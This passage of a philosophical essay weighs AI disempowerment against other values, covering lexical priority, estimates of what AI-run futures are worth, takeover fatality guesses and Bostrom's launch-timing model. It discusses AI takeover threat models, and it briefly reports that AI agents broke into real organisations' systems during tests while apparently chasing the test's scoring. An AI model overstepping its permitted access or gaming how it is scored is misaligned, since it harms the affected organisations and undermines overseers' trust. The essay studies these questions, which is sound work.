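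The same method works for futures. Suppose a mediocre future under human control is worth 40, a superb one 90, and a future under permanent AI control 10. The mediocre future is then as good as a gamble with a 37.5 per cent chance of the superb one and a 62.5 per cent chance of AI control. Someone who thought AI control much worse would want better odds, but would always accept the gamble if the chance of AI control were small enough.

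Lexical priority means ranking one harm above another so that no amount of the second can outweigh the first. The name comes from dictionary order, in which later letters matter only when the earlier ones match, so "azure" comes before "baby". Someone who gives disempowerment lexical priority in the strict form first compares how likely each option is to end in disempowerment, and considers anything else only to break a tie.

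Ranking one harm above every other difference in value is incompatible with continuity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson imagines that B is a fantastic social outcome, A is the same except that one person lives a happy minute longer, and C is an existential catastrophe. Many people feel that no chance of the extra minute, however high, would justify any risk of C. If they are right, no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Stefánsson notes that Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, also rules out every such gamble, because each one lowers that probability. But Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so people can follow it in practice and still accept continuity.

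The example is persuasive largely because an extra minute is worth so little. But a lexical ranking has the same implication when the gain is enormous. Suppose a policy would turn the mediocre future into the superb one but raise the probability of permanent disempowerment by one in a billion. Anyone who thinks disempowerment is lexically worse must reject the policy, even if the superb future were a thousand times better or the added risk were only one in a trillion.

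With the figures above, the policy adds 50 points and the added risk subtracts 80 billionths of a point. Someone using a single scale could still reject the policy, but only if they thought that falling from the superb future to AI control would lose more than a billion times as much value as the policy gains.

### Living with small risks

People accept small risks of death for small gains all the time, for example by crossing the road again to pick up a dropped £5 note. Stefánsson replies that this doesn't show that refusing would be irrational. But lexical priority would require people to refuse such risks constantly, because in almost every real choice one option carries slightly more risk than another.

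Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three policies towards such risks. One is to tolerate none at all. Huemer applies this policy to a view he finds in Parfit, that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outrank any quantity of lesser goods. Training almost anyone as an artist, and paying them to try, has a minute chance of producing a masterpiece, so under this policy, funding artists could absorb all the world's charitable money and leave nothing for the poor.

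Disempowerment would override other concerns in the same way. A decision about school funding might change the odds of humans keeping control by one in a trillion, and under a lexical ranking that difference alone would determine the choice. The quality of the future would matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which might never happen.

People could instead apply the priority only when the harm is certain. Huemer objects that almost nothing is certain, so the priority would never make a difference.

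His last policy sets a threshold and allows ordinary trade-offs for risks below it. Imagine you have $20,000 to give to the poor or to two struggling artists, who each need $10,000 to carry on. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Considered one at a time, each $10,000 should go to the poor, but considered together, both gifts should go to the artists, because the chance of at least one masterpiece is above the threshold. Two AI developers could create the same problem. If each plans a system with a risk just under the threshold, each is permitted to go ahead whatever the other does, but the two together are not.

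One response is to apply the threshold to whole courses of action instead of single acts. Someone then has to decide how much to count together, whether one company's products, a decade of the industry's work, or everything humanity will ever do. The longer the period, the more likely small risks are to add up to more than the threshold. The dispute continues, and *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

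Calling disempowerment infinitely bad would be worse than ranking it lexically. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out in *Millian Superiorities* that if a prize has infinite value, every gamble with some chance of winning it has the same infinite value. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinitely bad outcome would be as bad as a certainty, so reducing the chance would be pointless unless one could eliminate it entirely. On a lexical ranking, at least, a lower probability is still better.

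### Strong and weak superiority

The claim that no amount of one good can make up for another may mean either of two things, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define in *Value Superiority* (2015). One object is strongly superior to another if it is better than any number of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of the first is better than any number of the second. W. D. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, which is a claim of strong superiority. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life whose only pleasures were muzak and potatoes. That commits him only to weak superiority, since he could think this about a century of ecstasy without thinking it about a minute of it.

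In the case of AI, the things being compared might be centuries of civilisation. If a century under human control is strongly superior to one under AI control, a single human-controlled century is better than any number of AI-controlled ones. If it is only weakly superior, it might take a thousand human-controlled centuries to be better than any number of AI-controlled ones.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz then consider a row of objects that leads in small steps from the superior one to the inferior one. They prove that if the ranking is complete and transitive, and the first object is weakly superior to the last, some object in the row must be weakly superior to the next one.

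The first object in a sequence can be strongly superior to the last, meaning that one copy of it is better than any number of copies of the last, even if no object is strongly superior to the next. In one example, three objects are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before it. Copies of the third object never total more than 4, so one copy of the first is better than any number of them. But copies of the second approach a total of 6, so enough of them are better than one copy of the first. Enough copies of the third are also better than one copy of the second, because their total can exceed 3.

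This is possible only because the value a copy adds depends on what is already there. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider a principle they call Independence, under which one thing is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the second with the first never makes a larger whole worse. If Independence holds, strong superiority between the ends does require a strong break at some step, and anything weakly superior to another thing is also strongly superior to it.

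### One hundred steps from human control to none

The same reasoning applies to trade-offs between welfare and human control, meaning humanity's share of the decisions that shape civilisation. Suppose a future with full control and decent welfare is better than any future with no control, however high its welfare. Suppose also that enough extra welfare can always make up for losing one more percentage point of control. Then some future with 99 per cent control and more welfare is at least as good as the original, some future with 98 per cent control and still more welfare is at least as good as that one, and so on. After a hundred steps, a future with no control and enormous welfare is at least as good as the original, which contradicts the first assumption.

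So there must be some step, perhaps from 37 to 36 per cent control, and some starting level of welfare at which no improvement in welfare, however large, could make up for losing that one percentage point. This is hard to believe about any particular step.

The philosopher Larry Temkin made a parallel argument about gambles. He imagined a row of yearly incomes falling one dollar at a time from over a million dollars to nothing. A small risk of losing a dollar seems worth taking for a good enough chance of gaining one. Temkin argued that a series of such judgements leads to accepting some risk of ruin for the sake of one more dollar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found his proof faulty but replaced it with a better one.

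Five outcomes, from a (the best) to e (the worst), can illustrate their proof. Suppose b is as good as an even gamble between a and c, c is as good as an even gamble between b and d, and d is as good as an even gamble between c and e. Replacing c in the first gamble with its equivalent gamble, and then doing the same for d, gives a compound gamble that is as good as b but has a one-in-eight chance of ending in e and can do no better than a. For anyone who accepts these substitutions, small, reasonable-looking gambles over one point of human control likewise lead to risking all of it for one more point.

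### Defending a break

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves suspect that the argument goes wrong in the small gambles. As the outcomes get worse, they eventually stop being satisfactory. A person with a satisfactory life might reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a small gain, even if the unsatisfactory life is only slightly worse. The boundary may also be vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Each small gamble may look acceptable only because nobody can say which one crosses the boundary.

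On this defence, someone who thinks losing control is a separate kind of harm doesn't have to name the exact percentage at which the loss becomes catastrophic. They still have to accept that somewhere in the vague region a tiny further loss of control outweighs any gain, and they will have to choose a threshold when they act.

Stefánsson shows that such a view can be consistent. He allows ordinary trade-offs between outcomes that are not catastrophic, but blocks the chain of substitutions before it reaches the catastrophic ones, whose boundary may be fuzzy. He finds it too extreme to hold that no improvement, however large, could justify any risk of catastrophe, and suggests a compromise on which a large enough improvement can justify some risk. In his example, only the worst of ten outcomes is catastrophic, and the improvement must be at least seven places. Moving from third-worst to best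 could then justify some risk, but moving from third-worst to fourth-worst could not.

This compromise keeps the intuition about the extra happy minute, but it gives much less support to the view that preventing disempowerment should come before everything else. Going from a mediocre future to a superb one may be the kind of improvement that justifies some risk of disempowerment.

Other defenders might place the break where humans could no longer regain control. This line is less arbitrary than 37 per cent, and it explains why a one-point step could matter so much, because a small change in control could greatly change what happens afterwards. These defenders can deny that the futures on either side of the line differ only slightly in value.

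However, the chance of regaining control can also fall by degrees, from 50 per cent to 49 and eventually to one in a million, so the argument from small steps applies here too. Even if there were a sharp point of no return, how bad it was to pass it would depend on what came after. Being stuck for ever with something slightly worse than the alternative can be a very large loss because it never ends, but people could still compare it with other large losses.

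The third defence accepts weak superiority between neighbours but denies that the difference in value is drastic. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz offer two readings of their result. One is that small worsenings can never lead to something radically worse, so many supposed cases of superiority are illusions. The other is that one thing can be weakly superior to another while being only marginally better. In *Millian Superiorities*, they report that they could not agree on which reading to prefer.

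The second reading makes sense if the value of welfare has a ceiling. Suppose each percentage point of control is worth one point of value, and welfare can add any amount below 50 points. Full control with no welfare is then worth 100 points, so no amount of welfare could make up for losing all control. When welfare is low, people could still make up for losing one percentage point of control by raising welfare. Once welfare is worth 49.5 points, they no longer could, because welfare can add less than half a point more.

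Yet all of these outcomes are scored on a single numerical scale, and someone who maximises expected value on it will accept small risks of losing control. A policy that raised a future from 110 points to 145 would be well worth a one-in-a-billion chance of it. So even if no amount of welfare could make up for losing control, it can still be true that people should sometimes risk losing control for the sake of welfare.

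Whether control outranks welfare may also depend on what people already have. In an appendix to *Millian Superiorities*, John Broome and Rabinowicz suggest that food may outrank any amount of entertainment for hungry people, but that the order may be reversed for people with plenty to eat. Control over civilisation might likewise outrank further comfort for people who are already very comfortable, without outranking relief from poverty.

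### Incomparable outcomes and forbidden acts

One can give up the single scale without ranking anything lexically, for example by denying that the ranking is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed that two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and some third option is better than one of them but not the other. Suppose a comfortable AI-run future is neither better nor worse than a troubled human-run one, and that making the AI-run future slightly more comfortable doesn't change this. Then the two were not equally good, because if they had been, the slight improvement would have made the AI-run future better.

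In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Ruth Chang argued that two options may be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She called this fourth relation being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. A series of slightly better sculptors could lead from that one to Michelangelo, and it would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible.

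Neither incomparability nor parity helps to put disempowerment in a category of its own. If an AI-run future and a mediocre human-run one are incomparable or on a par, the AI-run future is not worse. Both relations are also symmetric, and they could easily hold between two human-run futures, such as a civilisation of scholars and one of athletes. People who cannot rank two options are usually free to choose either, whereas under lexical priority they would have no choice.

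Giving up completeness doesn't remove the break between neighbours either. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a version of their result that needs only transitivity. If there is some number of the first object in a row that no number of the last object is better than, then the same is true of some object in the row and the one right after it.

Moral constraints, such as a right not to be ruled without consent, can also rule out trade-offs, but they limit acts and do not rank outcomes. Huemer cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. As such constraints are usually understood, a judge may not convict one innocent person even to stop two other judges from each doing the same.

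A constraint against imposing AI rule would work similarly. Suppose a developer could stop two rivals from putting the whole world permanently under AI control, but only by putting one country under AI control first. An absolute constraint would forbid this. Someone who ranked humanity's permanent disempowerment as worse than everything else would have to take over the country if that were the surest way to prevent that outcome. The two views can require opposite actions, so accepting the constraint is no reason to accept the ranking.

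Absolute constraints are also hard to apply to actions that only risk causing harm. Any criminal court that convicts people will sometimes convict an innocent person, and Huemer argues that requiring complete certainty would mean never punishing anyone. Developers who refused to take any risk of imposing AI rule might similarly have to stop building AI.

### Extreme suffering as a rival

Some philosophers would put extreme suffering, rather than disempowerment, in a category of its own. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) cites Jamie Mayerfeld's view that suffering of a certain intensity and duration takes priority over any amount of mild suffering. Critics also use the argument from small steps against this view, since pain can vary by small degrees from torture to a stubbed toe.

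Vinding answers with weak superiority, reversed to apply to bad things. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Then enough stubbed toes can be worse than one second of torture, enough one-second episodes can be worse than a two-second episode, and enough two-second episodes can be worse than a three-second one. No step contains a strong break, although three seconds of torture are still worse than any number of stubbed toes. As with control, this shows that the view is consistent but not that the difference is radical.

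Mayerfeld's view, as Vinding describes it, ranks extreme suffering only against milder suffering. Preventing extreme suffering takes priority over everything else only if it also takes priority over happiness and other goods. Knutsson, who sees value lexicality as one route to a suffering-focused ethic, distinguishes between giving some bad things priority over other bad things and giving bad things priority over good ones. Vinding mentions views on which the total value of happy lives approaches a limit as their number grows, but the total badness of miserable lives does not.

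If any harm outranks every other difference in value, extreme suffering seems a better candidate than comfortable life under AI. A person being tortured may find it unbearable and be unable to think of anything that would make it worthwhile, while someone living comfortably under AI rule might find the arrangement acceptable or not think about it at all.

Someone who puts human control first and someone who puts preventing extreme suffering first would rank many futures differently. Only the first would consider a peaceful AI-run galaxy with no torment a catastrophe. A human-run future with 10^35 inhabitants could be wonderful for nearly all of them, but if one in ten billion lived in torment, it would still have 10^25 victims. Extinction belongs with disempowerment in Bostrom's category, but it would also end torment, so someone who gave lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering might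 prefer it to many futures that other people hope for.

Preventing extreme suffering and preventing disempowerment cannot both take absolute priority. If preventing extreme suffering does, any reduction in its probability, however small, justifies any increase in the probability of disempowerment. If preventing disempowerment does, people would have to accept a much higher chance of torment across the galaxy to reduce the probability of disempowerment by one in a billion. Many people would want to avoid both conclusions and might, for example, accept a slightly higher risk of disempowerment to halve the risk of torment on that scale. But they would then be weighing disempowerment against another harm, and would need a further reason for refusing to weigh it against very large goods.

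## How much a future run by AI would be worth

To weigh disempowerment against other gains and losses, people need a rough estimate of how much value a future run by AI would contain. Suppose an ordinary future under human control is worth 40 on a scale where 0 is an empty universe and 100 is the best feasible future. If AI-run futures are worth about 0, losing control is about as bad as extinction, and it makes sense to put the two in one category. If they are worth 30, losing control lowers the value by only 10 points, while improving a human-run future from 40 to 60 would add 20. Grouping disempowerment with extinction would then be a poor guide to what to do.

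Some writers think a future run by AI would be worth almost nothing, some think it could be worth a good fraction of a human-run future or even more, and some fear it would be worse than an empty universe.

### Shares of resources and what they produce

One way to make the disagreement precise is to divide a future's resources among the groups that control them. Each group has a share s of the resources, and v is the score the whole future would get if everyone used resources the way that group does. The future's value is then

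V = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

The table applies this to an invented future in which AI systems have taken control but want different things.

| Group | Share of resources | Score if everyone did the same | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1% | 60 | 0.6 |
| AI systems that create good lives | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| AI systems that create nothing of value | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 16.6 |

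Humans use their resources fairly well here but add only 0.6 to the total, so cutting their share to a billionth, which is closer to what Nesov expects, would barely change it. The total depends mostly on how the AI systems use the other 99 per cent. If the ones that create good lives held half of all resources instead of a fifth, the future would score 40.6, slightly more than the ordinary human-run one. If instead a tenth of all resources went from the third group to running minds in agony, with a score of −200, the total would fall to −3.4.

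The formula assumes that doubling a group's resources doubles the value it produces. If each additional good adds less value than the one before, humanity's small share could account for much more of the total than the formula implies.

### Why a small error might lose almost everything

The case for a value near zero draws heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" (2009). He argued that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one can make the result worthless. For example, an AI that had almost every human value but no wish to avoid boredom might find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Another AI might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It could fill the universe with minds that feel they have made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when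 they have not.

The value of a future run by AI depends on how hard the AI optimises. A person with slightly odd values has limited money and energy and has to get along with other people. A superintelligence with the same values could rearrange galaxies to suit them, and it would always use matter for things its goals included over things they left out. An AI that pursued several different goals, or accepted limits on what it may do to others, would not push any one goal so far. Even rigid moral rules might preserve most of what people care about, if people chose them well.

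The fragility of value also threatens human-run futures. People's values could drift a long way in a million years, and people today disagree about what is valuable. If any small departure from the right values loses almost everything, most human-run futures will lose almost everything too. Someone who accepts the argument in full should therefore lower their estimate of how much both kinds of future are worth, which narrows the gap between them. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that humans start from roughly the right place and can correct their values as they learn, whereas an AI with the wrong goal would have no reason to change it.

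### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), he asked how happy people should be with what an AI pursuing its own goals would do with the universe.

Christiano warned against answering by analogy. People who think of AI systems as humanity's children imagine them spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He thought it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also worried that developers would soon be able to build AI systems that seemed more sympathetic than humans, so that anyone who objected to putting them in charge would look like a moral monster.

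Whether an AI deserves sympathy is separate from whether its goals are good. It might be wrong to make a conscious AI suffer, and also a disaster to let it decide what to do with the galaxies. Christiano thought an AI's goals mattered far more for the long-run future than whether it deserved sympathy. An AI that wanted to produce some kind of object might happen to produce conscious ones, but he expected little value from this because nobody would be trying to make their experiences good.

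Christiano did think that some unaligned AI systems would be worth putting in charge. In his example, programmers simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation like ours appears, then give it control of the real world. Its members would not share all our values, but it is hard to say why theirs should be worse. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and Christiano thought that would be much better for everyone than each of them running a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation could take over another's world without giving up its own, so he suggested testing whether the simulated one would hand over control in the same situation. He admitted that the plan was insane and hopelessly impractical, but used it to argue that alignment with humans cannot be the only thing that makes a successor good.

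Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, a future run by a good successor must be worth at least 90. His estimate for unaligned AI in general was much lower. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect the AI's own flourishing to recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. Whether losing the other three-quarters would count as an existential catastrophe again depends on the cut-off.

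Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an AI that was probably a good successor, because with aligned AI people could keep thinking about what they want before doing anything irreversible.

In "My views on 'doom'" (2023), Christiano distinguished between AI takeover, mass death and a ruined future, which people often treat as one outcome. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 per cent for systems that humans build and 7 per cent for later systems that AI builds. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of those 20 points, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

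He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within those ten years at 46 per cent. That is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. He told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15 per cent had much to do with his job.

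On these figures, more than half the risk of a ruined future comes from something other than AI takeover. If AI does take over, there is about a 50% chance that most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected takeover to be pretty bad on average, but he didn't think every future under AI would be terrible.

### Successors with good lives

On Greaves's definitions, AI rule need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI systems are sentient or create other beings whose lives go well. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argued that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice. If engineers could choose the traits of artificial creatures, those creatures could have better lives than humans do. Shiller concluded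 that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to the artificial creatures.

One could reject this argument by denying that the loss is small, since many people would regard the end of humanity as an enormous loss to themselves. But even those who accept the argument can fear an AI takeover, because Shiller has in mind creatures that people design to live well. An AI that a company trained to write software, and that seized power because the training went wrong, might not have a good life or any interest in creating good lives.

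Matthew Barnett, who expects humans to live comfortably on a small share of the world's income, is more hopeful about AI systems that nobody designed as successors. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that low estimates of the value of a future run by such systems often come from picturing a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or from assuming more generally that an unaligned AI would have alien or random preferences. But developers train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which makes random preferences less likely.

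Doubt about whether AI systems are conscious lowers the expected value of their lives, but not to nearly nothing. If they are 70 per cent likely to be conscious, their lives are worth 30 per cent less in expectation than human lives of the same quality. They might also be more conscious than humans, or more interested in creating happiness. These possibilities should raise the estimate somewhat, but they don't refute Christiano's point that good experiences are unlikely to become common unless someone is trying to create them.

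In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an optimistic future in which AI systems settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic future, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys all records of human history for their atoms. Alexander expects something in between, which he says he could consider catastrophic or basically fine depending on the details.

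The details he cares about include whether the AI systems are conscious, whether they are separate individuals, and whether they have art, science and philosophy. AI systems with almost any goal would develop some of these. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to help it make paperclips. But music may exist only because of quirks in the human brain, and developers who optimise an AI ruthlessly for one task might eliminate it.

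Some people hope to avoid disempowerment by merging with AI. Alexander doubts this would work for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but eventually the humans had nothing to add. He expects a human merged with an AI to end up weaker than an AI alone, so merging would not keep humans in charge.

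### Futures worse than nothing

An AI that cared about nothing humans value might still create suffering. "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, describes one way this could happen. A superintelligence that needed huge numbers of robots or software workers might build them to feel pain if that made them more effective. Pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since it is widespread among animals and seems to have evolved because it does this. Humans evolved to feel empathy partly because they had to live with each other, but a superintelligence with no equals might have no such reason to care how its workers felt.

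How likely an AI is to create enormous amounts of suffering depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create suffering on that scale without trying. If suffering needs a particular kind of self-awareness, an AI might create it only on purpose. An AI that cared only about humans, or only about minds very like theirs, could also pose this danger, because it could be just as indifferent to its software workers.

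AI systems could also cause suffering deliberately, for example to carry out a threat. But training seems more likely to make them indifferent to humans than hostile. If most AI-run futures have no value and a few contain vast suffering, the average value could be negative, which would make AI takeover worse in expectation than extinction.

A future run by humans could also have negative value. People can be cruel on purpose, and they already keep billions of animals in conditions that many people would find hard to defend. So even if some AI-run futures would have negative value, it doesn't follow that human control is safer. That depends on which humans would be in control.

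### Takeover by a human instead

Alexander would still have one worry even if AI systems had every good quality on his list. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far ahead of ours. He thinks we should still stop them if we can, because they would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property, and he adds that if they want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think.

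If an AI's use of force is evidence about its values, as that last remark implies, then so is a human's. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought supposes that either an AI system or a person using AI has taken over the world, and asks which would leave the better future.

He starts by comparing an average AI system with an average person. He considers the models of the time much nicer than most people, more patient, more honest and less selfish, and he attributes this to how each has been rewarded. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often profit from it during their lives. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors anyone.

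But the people or AI systems that seize power may not be average. Suppose nine in ten people would score 50 as ruler of the world and one in ten would score 25, while nine in ten AI systems would score 80 and one in ten would score 5. The average is 47.5 for people and 72.5 for AI systems. If only the worst tenth of each would ever seize power, however, a human takeover would score 25 and an AI takeover would score 5. The AI scores are more spread out because people know much less about what a future AI might want than about what humans want.

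Davidson thinks this reasoning overstates how strongly a takeover would suggest that an AI has bad goals. Almost any agent that cares only about results can get more of what it wants by taking power. A willingness to accept correction and to respect laws, property and other people's freedom would hold it back. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to instil that willingness, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to instil good goals. In the example, if half of all AI takeovers involved systems of average quality and half involved systems from the worst tenth, AI takeover would score about 39, well ahead of human takeover.

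Davidson expects a human who took over the world to be self-obsessed, with some of the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He grants that many such people behave badly because they gain from it, so a dictator who already had everything might behave better. He also expects an AI ruler to be more competent and so less likely to make a disastrous mistake, for example in handling threats, although a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

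One objection is that people know roughly what other people want. Even a bad ruler probably likes love, games and friendship, and once secure might let others enjoy them, whereas an AI might want something with no value. Davidson replies that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AI systems learn, so an AI would probably care about things that humans recognise. He may be right, but this doesn't answer the argument that value is fragile. Anyone would recognise the goal of Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI, which replays one wonderful experience for ever, but the future it creates would still be nearly worthless.

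Davidson himself raises another difficulty. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train future systems mostly on automated tasks such as writing software or playing games. That could give the systems drives to make progress minute by minute, to use resources well, or to avoid falling behind schedule. An AI with such drives might waste large parts of the future, though he expects it would still create a lot of value if developers had also trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest.

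Reports from 2026 give this worry some support. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the OpenAI case, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. That looks more like the narrow drive to complete tasks that Davidson describes than like malice. It also suggests that a model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act when breaking a rule could earn it a high score.

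Davidson only leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Even if he is right, AI takeover could be better than rule by a sadist and still lose nearly all of the future's value. His argument is a reason to work on preventing human takeover as well, but not a reason to accept either kind when both could be avoided.

Someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs a different comparison, between futures where alignment narrowly fails and futures where it narrowly succeeds. An AI that developers had nearly aligned would probably keep more human values than a typical AI that seized power. And if alignment narrowly succeeded, the people or governments that happened to control the AI might not use it well.

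### How many people would die

The estimates so far concern the reachable universe as a whole, and what would happen to the people alive at the time is a separate question. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all living people will die in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

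The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. AI systems expanding as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill everyone as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about humans, or expect others who care about humans, perhaps aliens, to reward them for it.

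A slight motive might not be enough if the AI systems were impatient or competing with each other in an industrial race. Taking this into account, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people at 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

Even if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself might kill people. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might kill many people to make victory more certain. But it might also keep people alive because it wants human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

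He also allows a 4 per cent chance of extinction because AI systems want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of AI. He counts such changes as death when people have not consented to them. His estimates add up to the 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die, which adds about another 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die.

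One reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of what you have. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that had to give up one distant galaxy to save the Earth might prefer to keep the galaxy, even if it had billions of others. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that much. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

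Greenblatt doesn't think the disagreement about deaths should change most people's priorities, because either way humans would lose control and the long-run future would probably be much less good. That is reasonable for someone who judges futures mainly by what happens to the galaxies, since the survival of eight billion people makes very little difference on the scale in the table above. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would give nearly all the weight to whether those people survive.

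### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom had earlier argued from the enormous number of possible future lives, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He says that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

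(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If it added only 20, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below a third.

The model does not imply that we should launch at 97 per cent, since waiting may make the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is only about eight months, because people die of other causes in the meantime. Someone who counted all future generations would usually want to wait much longer, since even a long delay puts very little of the reachable universe out of reach.

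In these models, Bostrom counts only the risk of extinction. He adds that the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because humans might survive it. Greenblatt's estimate helps show what that would require. If a takeover kills half of all people at once, the survivors need to live more than 80 years on average for the takeover to raise life expectancy above 40. To achieve that, AI rulers would have to provide the medicine that ageing bodies need as well as leave people alone. Nesov expects that even slightly caring AI systems would provide it, but this is a further assumption about their motives.

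If they did provide it, comfortable disempowerment would be far better for people alive today than never building superintelligence and dying within a few decades. Extinction would still be terrible, so on this view the two outcomes no longer belong in the same category, unless losing control itself makes people's lives much worse. The fate of the other galaxies would not count, and the arguments from freedom, consent and attachment would count only through their effect on people now alive.

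The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Others have objected that the life-expectancy model could favour a deal that killed 97 per cent of people to extend the lives of the remaining 3 per cent. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add diminishing returns to extra years of life, which favours more caution, and priority for the worst off, which favours an earlier launch. He also says that the analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

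Bostrom treats this way of counting as only one part of a more complex moral view. The count leaves out many things that people alive today want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. An old woman might give up her own chance at 1,400 years so that her grandchildren could grow up in a world that people still govern, and a calculation of her life expectancy would show only the loss.

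## Comparing the loss from disempowerment with the differences among good futures

How important it is to prevent a future run by AI depends partly on how good that future would be, and partly on what else people could do for the long run. If they could make a human-run future much better, that might matter more than making it slightly more likely.

### Beckstead's amendment

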